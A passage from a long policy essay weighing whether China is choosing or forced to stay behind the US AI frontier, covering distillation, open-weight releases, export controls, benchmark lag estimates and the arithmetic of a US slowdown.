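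Chinese officials have been more forthcoming, though not entirely consistent, and their later answers come closer to defending distillation than to denying it. In April a foreign ministry spokesperson called the American claims "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). On 1 August *Qiushi*, the party's main journal of theory, defended distillation as a legitimate practice that keeps AI open to the world. After the agencies' advisory, Beijing again rejected the charges, but also said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

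### How much does distillation contribute?

There is some independent evidence that Chinese developers train on the answers of American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements reached that conclusion, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026). But this evidence doesn't confirm the charges about fraudulent accounts, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times were still contested. Anthropic holds the account records, and it wants Congress to make large-scale distillation illegal, so it benefits if the problem looks big. Outsiders cannot check how many of the 200 million exchanges ended up in training data.

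Even if every exchange did, the total would be tiny compared with the data used in pre-training. At 1,000 tokens each, 200 million exchanges would contain 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 74 times as many. But post-training needs far less data. In January 2025 DeepSeek made several small open models much better at reasoning by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first accusation were 20 times that number. Distillation could therefore greatly improve how well a model reasons or writes code, even though it would add almost nothing to the model's pre-training.

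Kyle Chan drew the same distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expected efforts to prevent distillation to slow the smaller releases between flagships, because these depend on post-training. He thought the limits on renting chips abroad would do more harm to the flagships.

Events in November 2026 partly support this. One of Reuters' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's flagship GLM-5.5, so the effect may be wider than Chan thought. The safeguards also slowed Moonshot. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the company had started to use Google's and Meta's models instead. If these reports are right, distillation matters enough that losing it hurts these companies. But the reports rely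 on unnamed sources, and the new chip rule arrived in the same month, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from the safeguards and how much from the rule.

Training the same Chinese model with and without the outputs of American models would show how much distillation matters, but nobody outside the laboratories has done this. The public evidence therefore can't support the agencies' phrase "critical core". Still, distillation is probably more than a minor convenience, since many people inside Chinese companies seem to think they need it.

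A former ByteDance researcher, quoted by AI Under Heaven, said that some laboratories distilled from Claude "just to be fast", because they were short of chips and good data and faced fierce competition. These pressures explain the practice without assuming that China prefers second place. Even if the agencies are right that the government knew about the practice, that does not show that it ordered companies to distill. Still, by defending distillation in *Qiushi*, the party has accepted a method that keeps Chinese companies dependent on American laboratories, even though it calls for self-reliance.

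### ByteDance's decision not to copy

ByteDance has far more money than Moonshot, yet by the summer of 2026 its language models had fallen behind Moonshot's. Some ByteDance researchers thought distillation would help the company catch up. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI research division, Seed, that it would not learn from competitors' models, even if that meant falling behind for a while. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated by AI Under Heaven, his reason was that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, "but it will be difficult to truly surpass".

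ByteDance's policy predated the meeting. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises a report by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, who spoke to people familiar with the company's deliberations. In 2023 some ByteDance engineers used OpenAI's models in research on a smaller model. The company then banned output from OpenAI's models from its training data, and tested whether its own models' answers resembled GPT's, partly to catch annotators who might be secretly using GPT.

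Luo describes three major arguments inside Seed over whether to relax the rule. The first followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. The second came about a year later, when American laboratories were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in large numbers and Seed's researchers feared they could not keep up. Supporters of distillation said better data could make up for weaker chips, because answers from frontier models would show Seed which approaches worked, so it would not have to test every one.

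The release of Kimi K3 started the third argument. This time some researchers suggested that Seed learn only from open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own servers without breaking anyone's access rules. Zhang refused this compromise too. ByteDance may still distil from its own models, and TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) cautions that the report it relied on did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

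The Information, which broke the story, reported that ByteDance also wanted to avoid more trouble with Washington after years of conflict over TikTok. Luo's sources said TikTok had carried "almost zero" weight in the decision. People inside ByteDance have a reason to prefer the more flattering explanation, but two details support them. The 2023 rule came before distillation was a serious political issue, and a company worried only about Washington would have had less reason to forbid learning from Chinese open models such as K3.

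ByteDance also has the money to wait. World Journal's *反擊美相關指控 張一鳴：字節跳動內部拒絕AI模型蒸餾* cites an estimate that ByteDance's model business brings in $4 billion a year, more than all other Chinese model companies combined. A start-up that has to impress investors with every release would find it much harder to accept falling behind for a year.

Some ByteDance employees say the ban is part of the reason their models lag behind those of other Chinese laboratories. If they are right, distillation gives its users a considerable advantage. But Moonshot may simply have done better research, and ByteDance's models are hard for outsiders to judge. Still, Zhang's ban is some of the best evidence that a major Chinese company wants to lead. He gave up a cheap way to stay closer to the leaders because, he said, it would not get ByteDance to the front.

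### Why the companies give their models away

Most of the other leading developers release open-weight models. ChinaTalk calls this openness the "secret sauce" of Chinese AI companies, which gave up revenue but gained trust, users around the world and a recognised name. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before it released R1, and it would have been much harder for the company to get their attention with a closed model.

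Releasing models openly also helps the companies attract customers who would not trust a Chinese service with their data. A European hospital that refuses to send patient records to a server in China can download Qwen and run it on its own machines. It can also adapt the model, and it doesn't have to worry that the developer will cut off access. But the companies usually keep their training data and training code private, so the hospital can't inspect everything.

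Liang gave a different reason in his 2024 interview. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one, and said that technical people take pride in seeing others build on their work. A company that publishes its work can therefore attract such people more easily, which matters to laboratories that pay researchers far less than American ones do. The state also encourages openness through the AI+ programme, Xi's speeches and payments such as Hangzhou's.

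All these benefits are larger for a company that is behind. A developer with the world's best model already has a reputation, and loses more sales by giving the model away. If openness is a follower's tactic, companies should release their models openly when they fall behind and stop when they get ahead.

Baidu's Robin Li argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. He changed course after DeepSeek's success, and Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. ByteDance, by contrast, has kept almost all its language models closed, even while trailing its Chinese rivals. It already has the most-used chatbot in China and a large cloud business, so it has less need of the attention that free weights bring. A company's customers may influence whether it releases weights as much as its place in the rankings does.

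Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek would not close its models, because building a strong technical ecosystem was more important. He has kept his word so far, but DeepSeek has not yet had a clear lead that it would risk losing by staying open.

### Signs that openness has limits

In November 2026 Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights, a notable change for one of the world's most downloaded families of open models. Alibaba made this change even though it had not overtaken the American laboratories. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, link the decision to fears about hacking and to rules that Beijing had proposed a month earlier. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models at about the same time. In October the security firm CrowdStrike had reported that hackers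 used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

In July, Reuters reported that Chinese commerce ministry officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carried the report, also describes a proposal legal experts made in May. It would require a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones, and would ban the most sensitive frontier models from public release or from use outside China.

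On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. By ChinaTalk's reading, a company would need a licence to export the weights and core methods of any large model that crossed one of three thresholds:

- It used at least 10²⁶ operations of computing in training, about five times the largest Chinese training runs so far.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, as K3 does.
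- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or number of uses.

According to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, 2026), the second test covers only models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or social stability.

The draft leaves considerable room for openness. It excludes technology that is already public, so nobody would have to withdraw K3, and the ministries promise automatic licences for open-source exports. It also exempts access through apps and websites, so foreign customers could keep using Chinese models that way. But this exemption may push companies towards closed models even without an official decision to favour them, because a company selling access from its own servers in China would need no licence, while one publishing new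 weights would have to go through the ministries first.

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In recent years Beijing has used this export list mainly for technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing. By adding large models to the list, Beijing is treating them as national assets, which is some evidence that the leadership cares about the frontier. It isn't evidence that China expects to be first, because a government can want to protect the second-best models in the world, or fear what hackers would do with them.

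Chan regards Beijing's tolerance of open models as a sign that it is not racing, and Beijing still tolerated them in late November. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the controls were still a draft, but companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registration in October to release models openly and license them abroad. Officials would face a harder decision if a Chinese company built the world's best model and asked to publish its weights. The automatic licence for open source suggests that they would agree, though the top-ten threshold would let them refuse.

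## How far behind Chinese models are, and what the gap can prove

By the most careful measures, no Chinese company has yet had the world's best general model to publish or withhold, but estimates of the lag vary widely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, lagged by about a month and a half on one popular index and about five months on another. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that Chinese state media claimed earlier that year that the gap had "largely disappeared".

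### Counting the lag in months

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) into a single score. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each AI model the score that best predicts its results. Success on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more, and a model can get a score without taking every test. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

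The scores are not very precise. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 in the spring of 2026, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range equals about nine months of progress. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, but a difference of a month or two between estimates still means little.

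The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models, uses a similar method. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, CAISI assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. It gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

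On this basis, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, to be about eight months behind. The model scored 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 90 percent of the time. CAISI later found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

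The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in cyber ability alone. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on the main simulated attack, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. The estimate of four to seven months therefore slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, although AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

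### Ranks and percentages

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026. By mid-September K3 was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times. K3 had not become worse, and since rankings don't show how far apart models are, it could have dropped six places even if the models that passed it were only slightly better.

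The scores behind the ranking are more informative. In the summer, K3 scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates the scores between the two sets, so the increase from 3 points to 18 does not necessarily mean the gap grew sixfold.

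Stanford University's 2026 AI Index has the most quoted figure, a gap of 2.7 percent in March. It concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 (Business Today, 2026). But Bloomberg Intelligence, using the LiveBench benchmark, found a gap of about 15 percent earlier in 2026 and 9 percent in May. That gap fell to 3 percent only after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Even then, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

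A percentage gap is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. The previous edition of Stanford's report compared models using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers and the votes produce ratings like those in chess. If the 2026 figure comes from similar ratings, the leader might have 1,500 points and the best Chinese model 1,460. People would then prefer the leader's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small difference in preference, but the models could still differ greatly on tasks too hard for most voters to judge.

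### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of tests makes a large difference. By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old, where CAISI found eight months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and included some that developers could not have trained on. Some of its scores were:

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
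|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Drawn from a university's training platform | 71% | 32% |

The two software tests show the difference best, with a gap of 7 points on the public one and 34 on the private one. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the cyber tasks, which come from an existing platform. The mathematics test is also too easy to show much of a gap, because both models get nearly everything right.

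Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes this as standard practice at many laboratories, which buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail. American laboratories do it too, so tuning makes the gap look too small only if it inflates Chinese models' scores more. According to the article, GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its leading American rivals. If so, benchmark scores would overstate its overall ability more than theirs.

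A developer also decides which results to publish. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the benchmarks were about images or agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and none was about cyber ability or advanced mathematics. K3 did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

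The same problem explains why the two estimates for K3 differ. Agent tasks and short programming tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at both. scaling01 regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the Epoch index as a better measure of general ability. That seems right, so the smaller gap is real for a company that only wants help with ordinary office work or programming.

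The measured gap also depends on which dates are compared. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. Alibaba released a Qwen model of similar ability in July 2025, three months after o3's release and seven months after its announcement, although OpenAI may have improved o3 in between. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before its limited release in April. Laboratories rarely disclose when they finish training a model, so nearly all published lags compare release dates. If American companies test their models for longer before release than Chinese companies do, those lags are too short.

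Some studies compare open models with closed ones, and others compare Chinese models with American ones. These comparisons group models differently, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open and American, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is closed and Chinese. They gave similar answers in early 2026 because the best open models were Chinese. The answers will differ more if more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did in November. Epoch found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so even a single index can give different lags, depending on how one calculates them.

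### How the lag has changed

The lag was probably longer in 2023 than it is now. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. There has been no clear trend since mid-2025. The table uses Epoch's scores to compare each of five Chinese models with the first American model to score at least as high.

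| Chinese model | Score | First American model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 145.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 (7 April 2026) | 149.9 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.1 |

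This count makes the lags slightly too short, because every American model in the table scored higher than its Chinese counterpart. The measured lag also depends heavily on when companies happen to release models. It fell from eight months to five in two weeks of April 2026, because GLM-5.1 had narrowly missed GPT-5's score and Kimi K2.6 narrowly passed it. Scaling01 estimates a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months for K3, and Ahmed cites an Epoch figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. A lag of about half a year, varying by two or three months either way, fits all of these figures.

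The cyber gap narrowed and may then have widened. AISI puts it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models from most of 2025. But in April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro came near them.

K3 still trailed the best American models in July. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI also asked the models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models ran code of their choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 in none.

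The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain K3's weakness at cyber tasks. The public versions of the American models have safeguards against cyber requests, so they would give a developer few useful answers to train on. If this is right, the lag should be longest in the abilities that American companies restrict most.

The lag may soon grow. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to increase from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad, according to The Business Times. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. Ahmed thinks the overall gap could reach nine months.

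### Has any ability appeared first in a Chinese model?

None of these evaluations shows a Chinese model gaining a general ability before an American one. By Stanford's measure, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in early 2025, but OpenAI had already released a model that reasoned in steps. K3 came first in WebDev Arena, where models compete to build attractive web pages. It also tied with Claude Fable 5 for the best results on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for AI chips. Other models could already do both tasks, though less well. Skill with chip code is still valuable to a laboratory that is short of computing power, because more efficient code lets it run more experiments on the same chips.

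Chinese models' strongest claim to a lead is on price. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, cyber tasks that both models solved every time cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5. Actual costs may differ, because AISI ran DeepSeek's model through another provider. The advantage is much smaller against cheap American models. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks but up to 41 percent more expensive on the other two.

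If a Chinese company were the first to produce a new general ability, it would be hard to argue that Chinese companies prefer to follow. None has done so, which is weaker evidence that they do prefer to follow, because the shortage of chips could also explain it.

### What a steady lag can prove

A shortage of chips and money, partly offset by distillation and falling training costs, would produce much the same lag as a preference for following. If nobody in China cared about the frontier, the lag could stay steady, but it might just as easily grow or shrink.

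This example uses invented numbers to show how seeing a steady lag changes the probability of each explanation. Choice, constraint and indifference start out equally likely, and the chance of seeing a steady lag is 0.8 under choice or constraint and 0.5 under indifference. A China that wants to lead but cannot counts as constrained. Each explanation's updated probability is its starting probability times its chance of a steady lag, divided by the sum of those products for all three.

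| Explanation | At the start | Chance of a steady lag | After one steady year | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Constraint | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Indifference | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The steady lag makes it less likely that China is indifferent to frontier AI, but it fits equally well with China choosing to stay second and being unable to catch up. Ten more years of the same lag, or more precise measurements of it, wouldn't show which explanation is right.

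Someone could dispute the numbers that produce the tie. Many rival companies build Chinese models, and it is not obvious how Beijing would keep them all a steady distance behind. If that lowers the chance of a steady lag under choice from 0.8 to 0.6, the probabilities after one year become 0.32 for choice, 0.42 for constraint and 0.26 for indifference. This modestly favours constraint, but the difference comes entirely from a judgement about Chinese companies rather than from the lag.

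### Evidence that would separate choice from constraint

An observation can separate these explanations only if it is much more likely under one than another. One such observation would be more informative than any number of benchmark results. Suppose inspectors found that China's leading laboratories had left thousands of their best chips idle for a year, and that the chance of this was 0.4 under choice, 0.05 under constraint and 0.3 under indifference. If we start from the probabilities after one steady year, this finding would raise the probability of choice to 0.63, lower that of constraint to 0.08 and put indifference at 0.29.

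| Observation | If second place is a choice | If chips and money are the limit | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chips at the leading laboratories | Some idle, or moved to other work | In constant use | Prices for Nvidia's H200 servers have tripled |
| A finished model better than any American one | Kept back | Released quickly, unless it is dangerous | None known |
| Chips become plentiful | The lag stays about the same | The lag shrinks | Not tested |
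| A laboratory nearly catches up | It eases off | It keeps pushing | Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro and is planning K4 |

The record on chips and on Moonshot's conduct points to constraint, though it is evidence about companies and not about what Beijing wants.

Finished models are the hardest evidence to check, because a company can withhold one without telling anyone. A delayed release alone would not show a preference for second place. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cyber risks, but outsiders could already test the model by then, and it was still behind the American leaders. American companies have held models back for similar reasons. Strong evidence of a preference for second place would be a Chinese model that was ahead of every American one and stayed private with no safety or commercial reason.

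The chip test would probably take a year or more, because several laboratories would have to release models trained on the new chips. The lag in Epoch's index has swung between three and eight months because of release dates alone, so a fall from seven months to five after one new model would prove nothing.

Chinese laboratories have lost rented computing power since November 2026. If their lag grows to nine months, they probably had little computing power in reserve, which would count against the idea that they were holding back. The longer lag would not show what they would do with more computing power.

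Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming, web pages and other everyday work, and lag most on hard mathematics, cyber attacks and unfamiliar puzzles. A focus on wide use would produce this pattern, since businesses pay for the first group of abilities, but so would tuning to public benchmarks and learning from American models. The laboratories' research budgets would be better evidence. If the laboratories use their scarce chips to develop abilities that few customers need yet, such as advanced mathematics, they are probably trying to reach the frontier.

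## Whether second place is tenable if AI speeds up, or if America slows down

Being six months behind could matter much more in future than it has so far. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lab six months ahead could have a far more capable model than its rivals. If American labs deliberately slow down, they may have not much more than six months before a Chinese company catches up.

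### The same lag, a wider gap

One measure of a model's ability is the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Fudan University, summarising a report by Anthropic, says this length doubles about every four months. Models could handle roughly four-minute tasks in March 2024, and later ones could handle 12-hour tasks.

Suppose a Chinese model can complete 10-hour tasks and is six months behind the best American one. If task length doubles every seven months, the American model can complete tasks of about 18 hours (10 × 2^(6/7)). If it doubles every four months, the American model can complete tasks of about 28 hours (10 × 2^(6/4)).

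| Task length doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 3.4 months |
| 2 months | 8 times | 1.7 months |

Chinese laboratories would therefore have to keep shortening their lag in time to stay the same distance behind in ability. How much that distance matters depends on the task. Both models in the example could draft a letter, but the simulated network attack that government evaluators used to test Kimi K3 would take an expert about 20 hours. A model limited to 10-hour tasks would probably fail at it, while one that can manage 28-hour tasks might succeed.

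If AI progress sped up, a country that prefers to follow would save more money by waiting six months, but its model would be further behind the best one.

### Could a lead become permanent?

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. The argument for a permanent lead is that, because of this feedback, the laboratory with the best model uses it for research, gets a better model sooner and then works even faster, while its rival gets less help at every step.

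But the feedback alone does not lengthen the lag. Suppose an American laboratory builds a model that doubles its research speed, and a Chinese laboratory builds an equally good one six months later. In those six months, the American laboratory does research that used to take a year. The Chinese laboratory then doubles its speed too and does the same work in six months. It stays six months behind as long as AI speeds up both laboratories equally.

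The lag grows if the Chinese laboratory gets less help from AI, perhaps because it has too few chips to run as many AI researchers. Suppose the same model speeds up the Chinese laboratory's research by only 50%. The Chinese laboratory would then need another 10 months to match what the American laboratory has achieved a year after its breakthrough, and the delay would keep growing. In this example, the shortage of chips prolongs the American lead more than the original lag does.

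The leader might also use its advantage to hold the rival back, for example by disabling the rival's data centres or threatening it with weapons it could not counter. American leaders often talk as if the stakes were that high. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

A close second might keep up even if AI speeds up, because ideas leak and rivals copy them. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that distillation helps Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels" despite having less computing power. But a developer can only distil a model whose answers it can collect. If American laboratories kept their best models for internal research, Chinese ones would have to rely on published ideas, former employees or theft.

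Adoption also takes time, as Jeffrey Ding's theory holds, and that delay would give a follower a chance to catch up. This argument works well for economic growth but less well for cyber attacks, because an attacker can use a better model almost immediately.

There may be a limit to how much AI can speed up AI research. If half of all research time goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, research can never go more than twice as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. That limit would slow the leader, but it wouldn't help a Chinese laboratory much, because a laboratory with fewer chips spends even more of its time waiting for experiments.

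A permanent lead therefore requires either strong feedback, good secrecy and a lasting advantage in chips, or a leader willing to use force. A large temporary gap requires much less and could still be dangerous for the country behind.

### Have the cyber models changed Beijing's mind?

Cyber ability is the most likely reason Beijing would decide that second place is unsafe. The best American models can exploit some flaws in widely used software that Chinese models cannot, and American companies restrict who may use the models for this. A Chinese bank may therefore be unable to check its own systems with tools that an attacker already has.

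Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in an essay published on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's, that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security as well as its critical information infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that November, the Chinese security firm Qi An Xin said that advanced models could find flaws and turn them into weapons in hours rather than months (The Standard, 2026).

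These warnings undercut the idea that lagging at the frontier does China little harm, though warning about hostile forces is part of Chen's job as security minister. Chen and the security industry recommended better defences. Chen wanted China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI risks, and people at Wuzhen called for using "AI to counter AI". Neither proposal is a call to race for the best general model, although better models would certainly help defenders.

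In July, Beijing let leading laboratories buy some H200s for training, and in October it proposed export controls on China's own most advanced models. Both moves would make sense if the leadership had concluded from American cyber models that frontier AI matters more for security than it had thought. But Beijing kept turning away most of the H200s, so the cyber models seem to have made it more concerned about security, but not willing to give up its chip policy.

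### How long a lead lasts if America slows down

American labs may decide to slow down while China is still behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Amodei proposed his own plan in September. He would put independent evaluators inside the companies, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and finally seek coordination with governments such as China's. He calls this pacing and says it does not mean halting training.

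Qian quotes Amodei as arguing that America's lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than that lead, he says, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

Suppose America is six months ahead, measured in months of progress at the old pace. If America halves its pace and China keeps its own, China gains half a month every month and catches up in 12 months (6 ÷ 0.5). If China also slows by a quarter because it has fewer American advances to follow, it gains only a quarter of a month every month and catches up in 24 months (6 ÷ 0.25).

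| American pace | Chinese pace | How long the six-month lead lasts | Extra time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | Full | 24 months | 6 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | Half | Indefinitely | No limit |

The last column shows how long slowing down delays America in reaching the same ability. If China keeps its own pace, America gains exactly six months however sharply it slows down, and Amodei's claim is correct. But America can gain more time than its lead if China slows too.

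How much China would slow is therefore crucial, and nobody knows. Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American methods to learn from and fewer strong models to distil, and would have to pay for more failed experiments. The delays after American companies strengthened their safeguards against distillation suggest that this would slow them. But as their models drew closer to American ones, they would also have a chance to come first, and investors might give them more money to try.

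If America slowed down, China's response would depend on what its government wants and what it is able to do. A government that wants to lead would push its laboratories harder. One that prefers to be a close second would let them slow down too, since otherwise they might pass the leader. A government mainly interested in adopting AI would change little, and one held back by a lack of chips might want to speed up but be unable to. An American slowdown would therefore be one of the best available tests of what China wants, but it would be risky for America.

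America would also keep its chips while it slowed down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies could use the computing power freed from developing new models to serve customers or do safety research, and argues that slowing down in America alone is worthwhile despite the threat from China. If a Chinese company came close, American laboratories could return those chips to training. So even if China caught up after a year, it could fall behind again.

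### Whether any lead would be large enough

Amodei believes an extra year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On his assumption about China, America would need a lead of a year or two to gain that much time. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be about enough and is two to four times the current lead.

Qian doubts that Washington would slow down even if it had such a lead. Qian also says that Chinese advantages such as researchers, electricity and data do little for frontier models, though people who fear that China is winning often cite them. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for a lack of chips.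 Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web, so Chinese and American laboratories train largely on the same material.

Each of these fears gives someone a reason to get further ahead before slowing down. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Amodei's essay is open to this objection because he asks democracies to keep their lead as large as possible. Slowing down shrinks the lead, so someone who always wants the largest one possible would never find a good time to do it.

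Qian's objection is political and does not affect Amodei's arithmetic. Washington could answer it by announcing in advance what lead would be enough, who would measure it and how much American companies would slow once they had it. Even without such a commitment, the current lead is large enough to allow some slowing, but Washington has not used it that way.

### What Beijing has said about pacing

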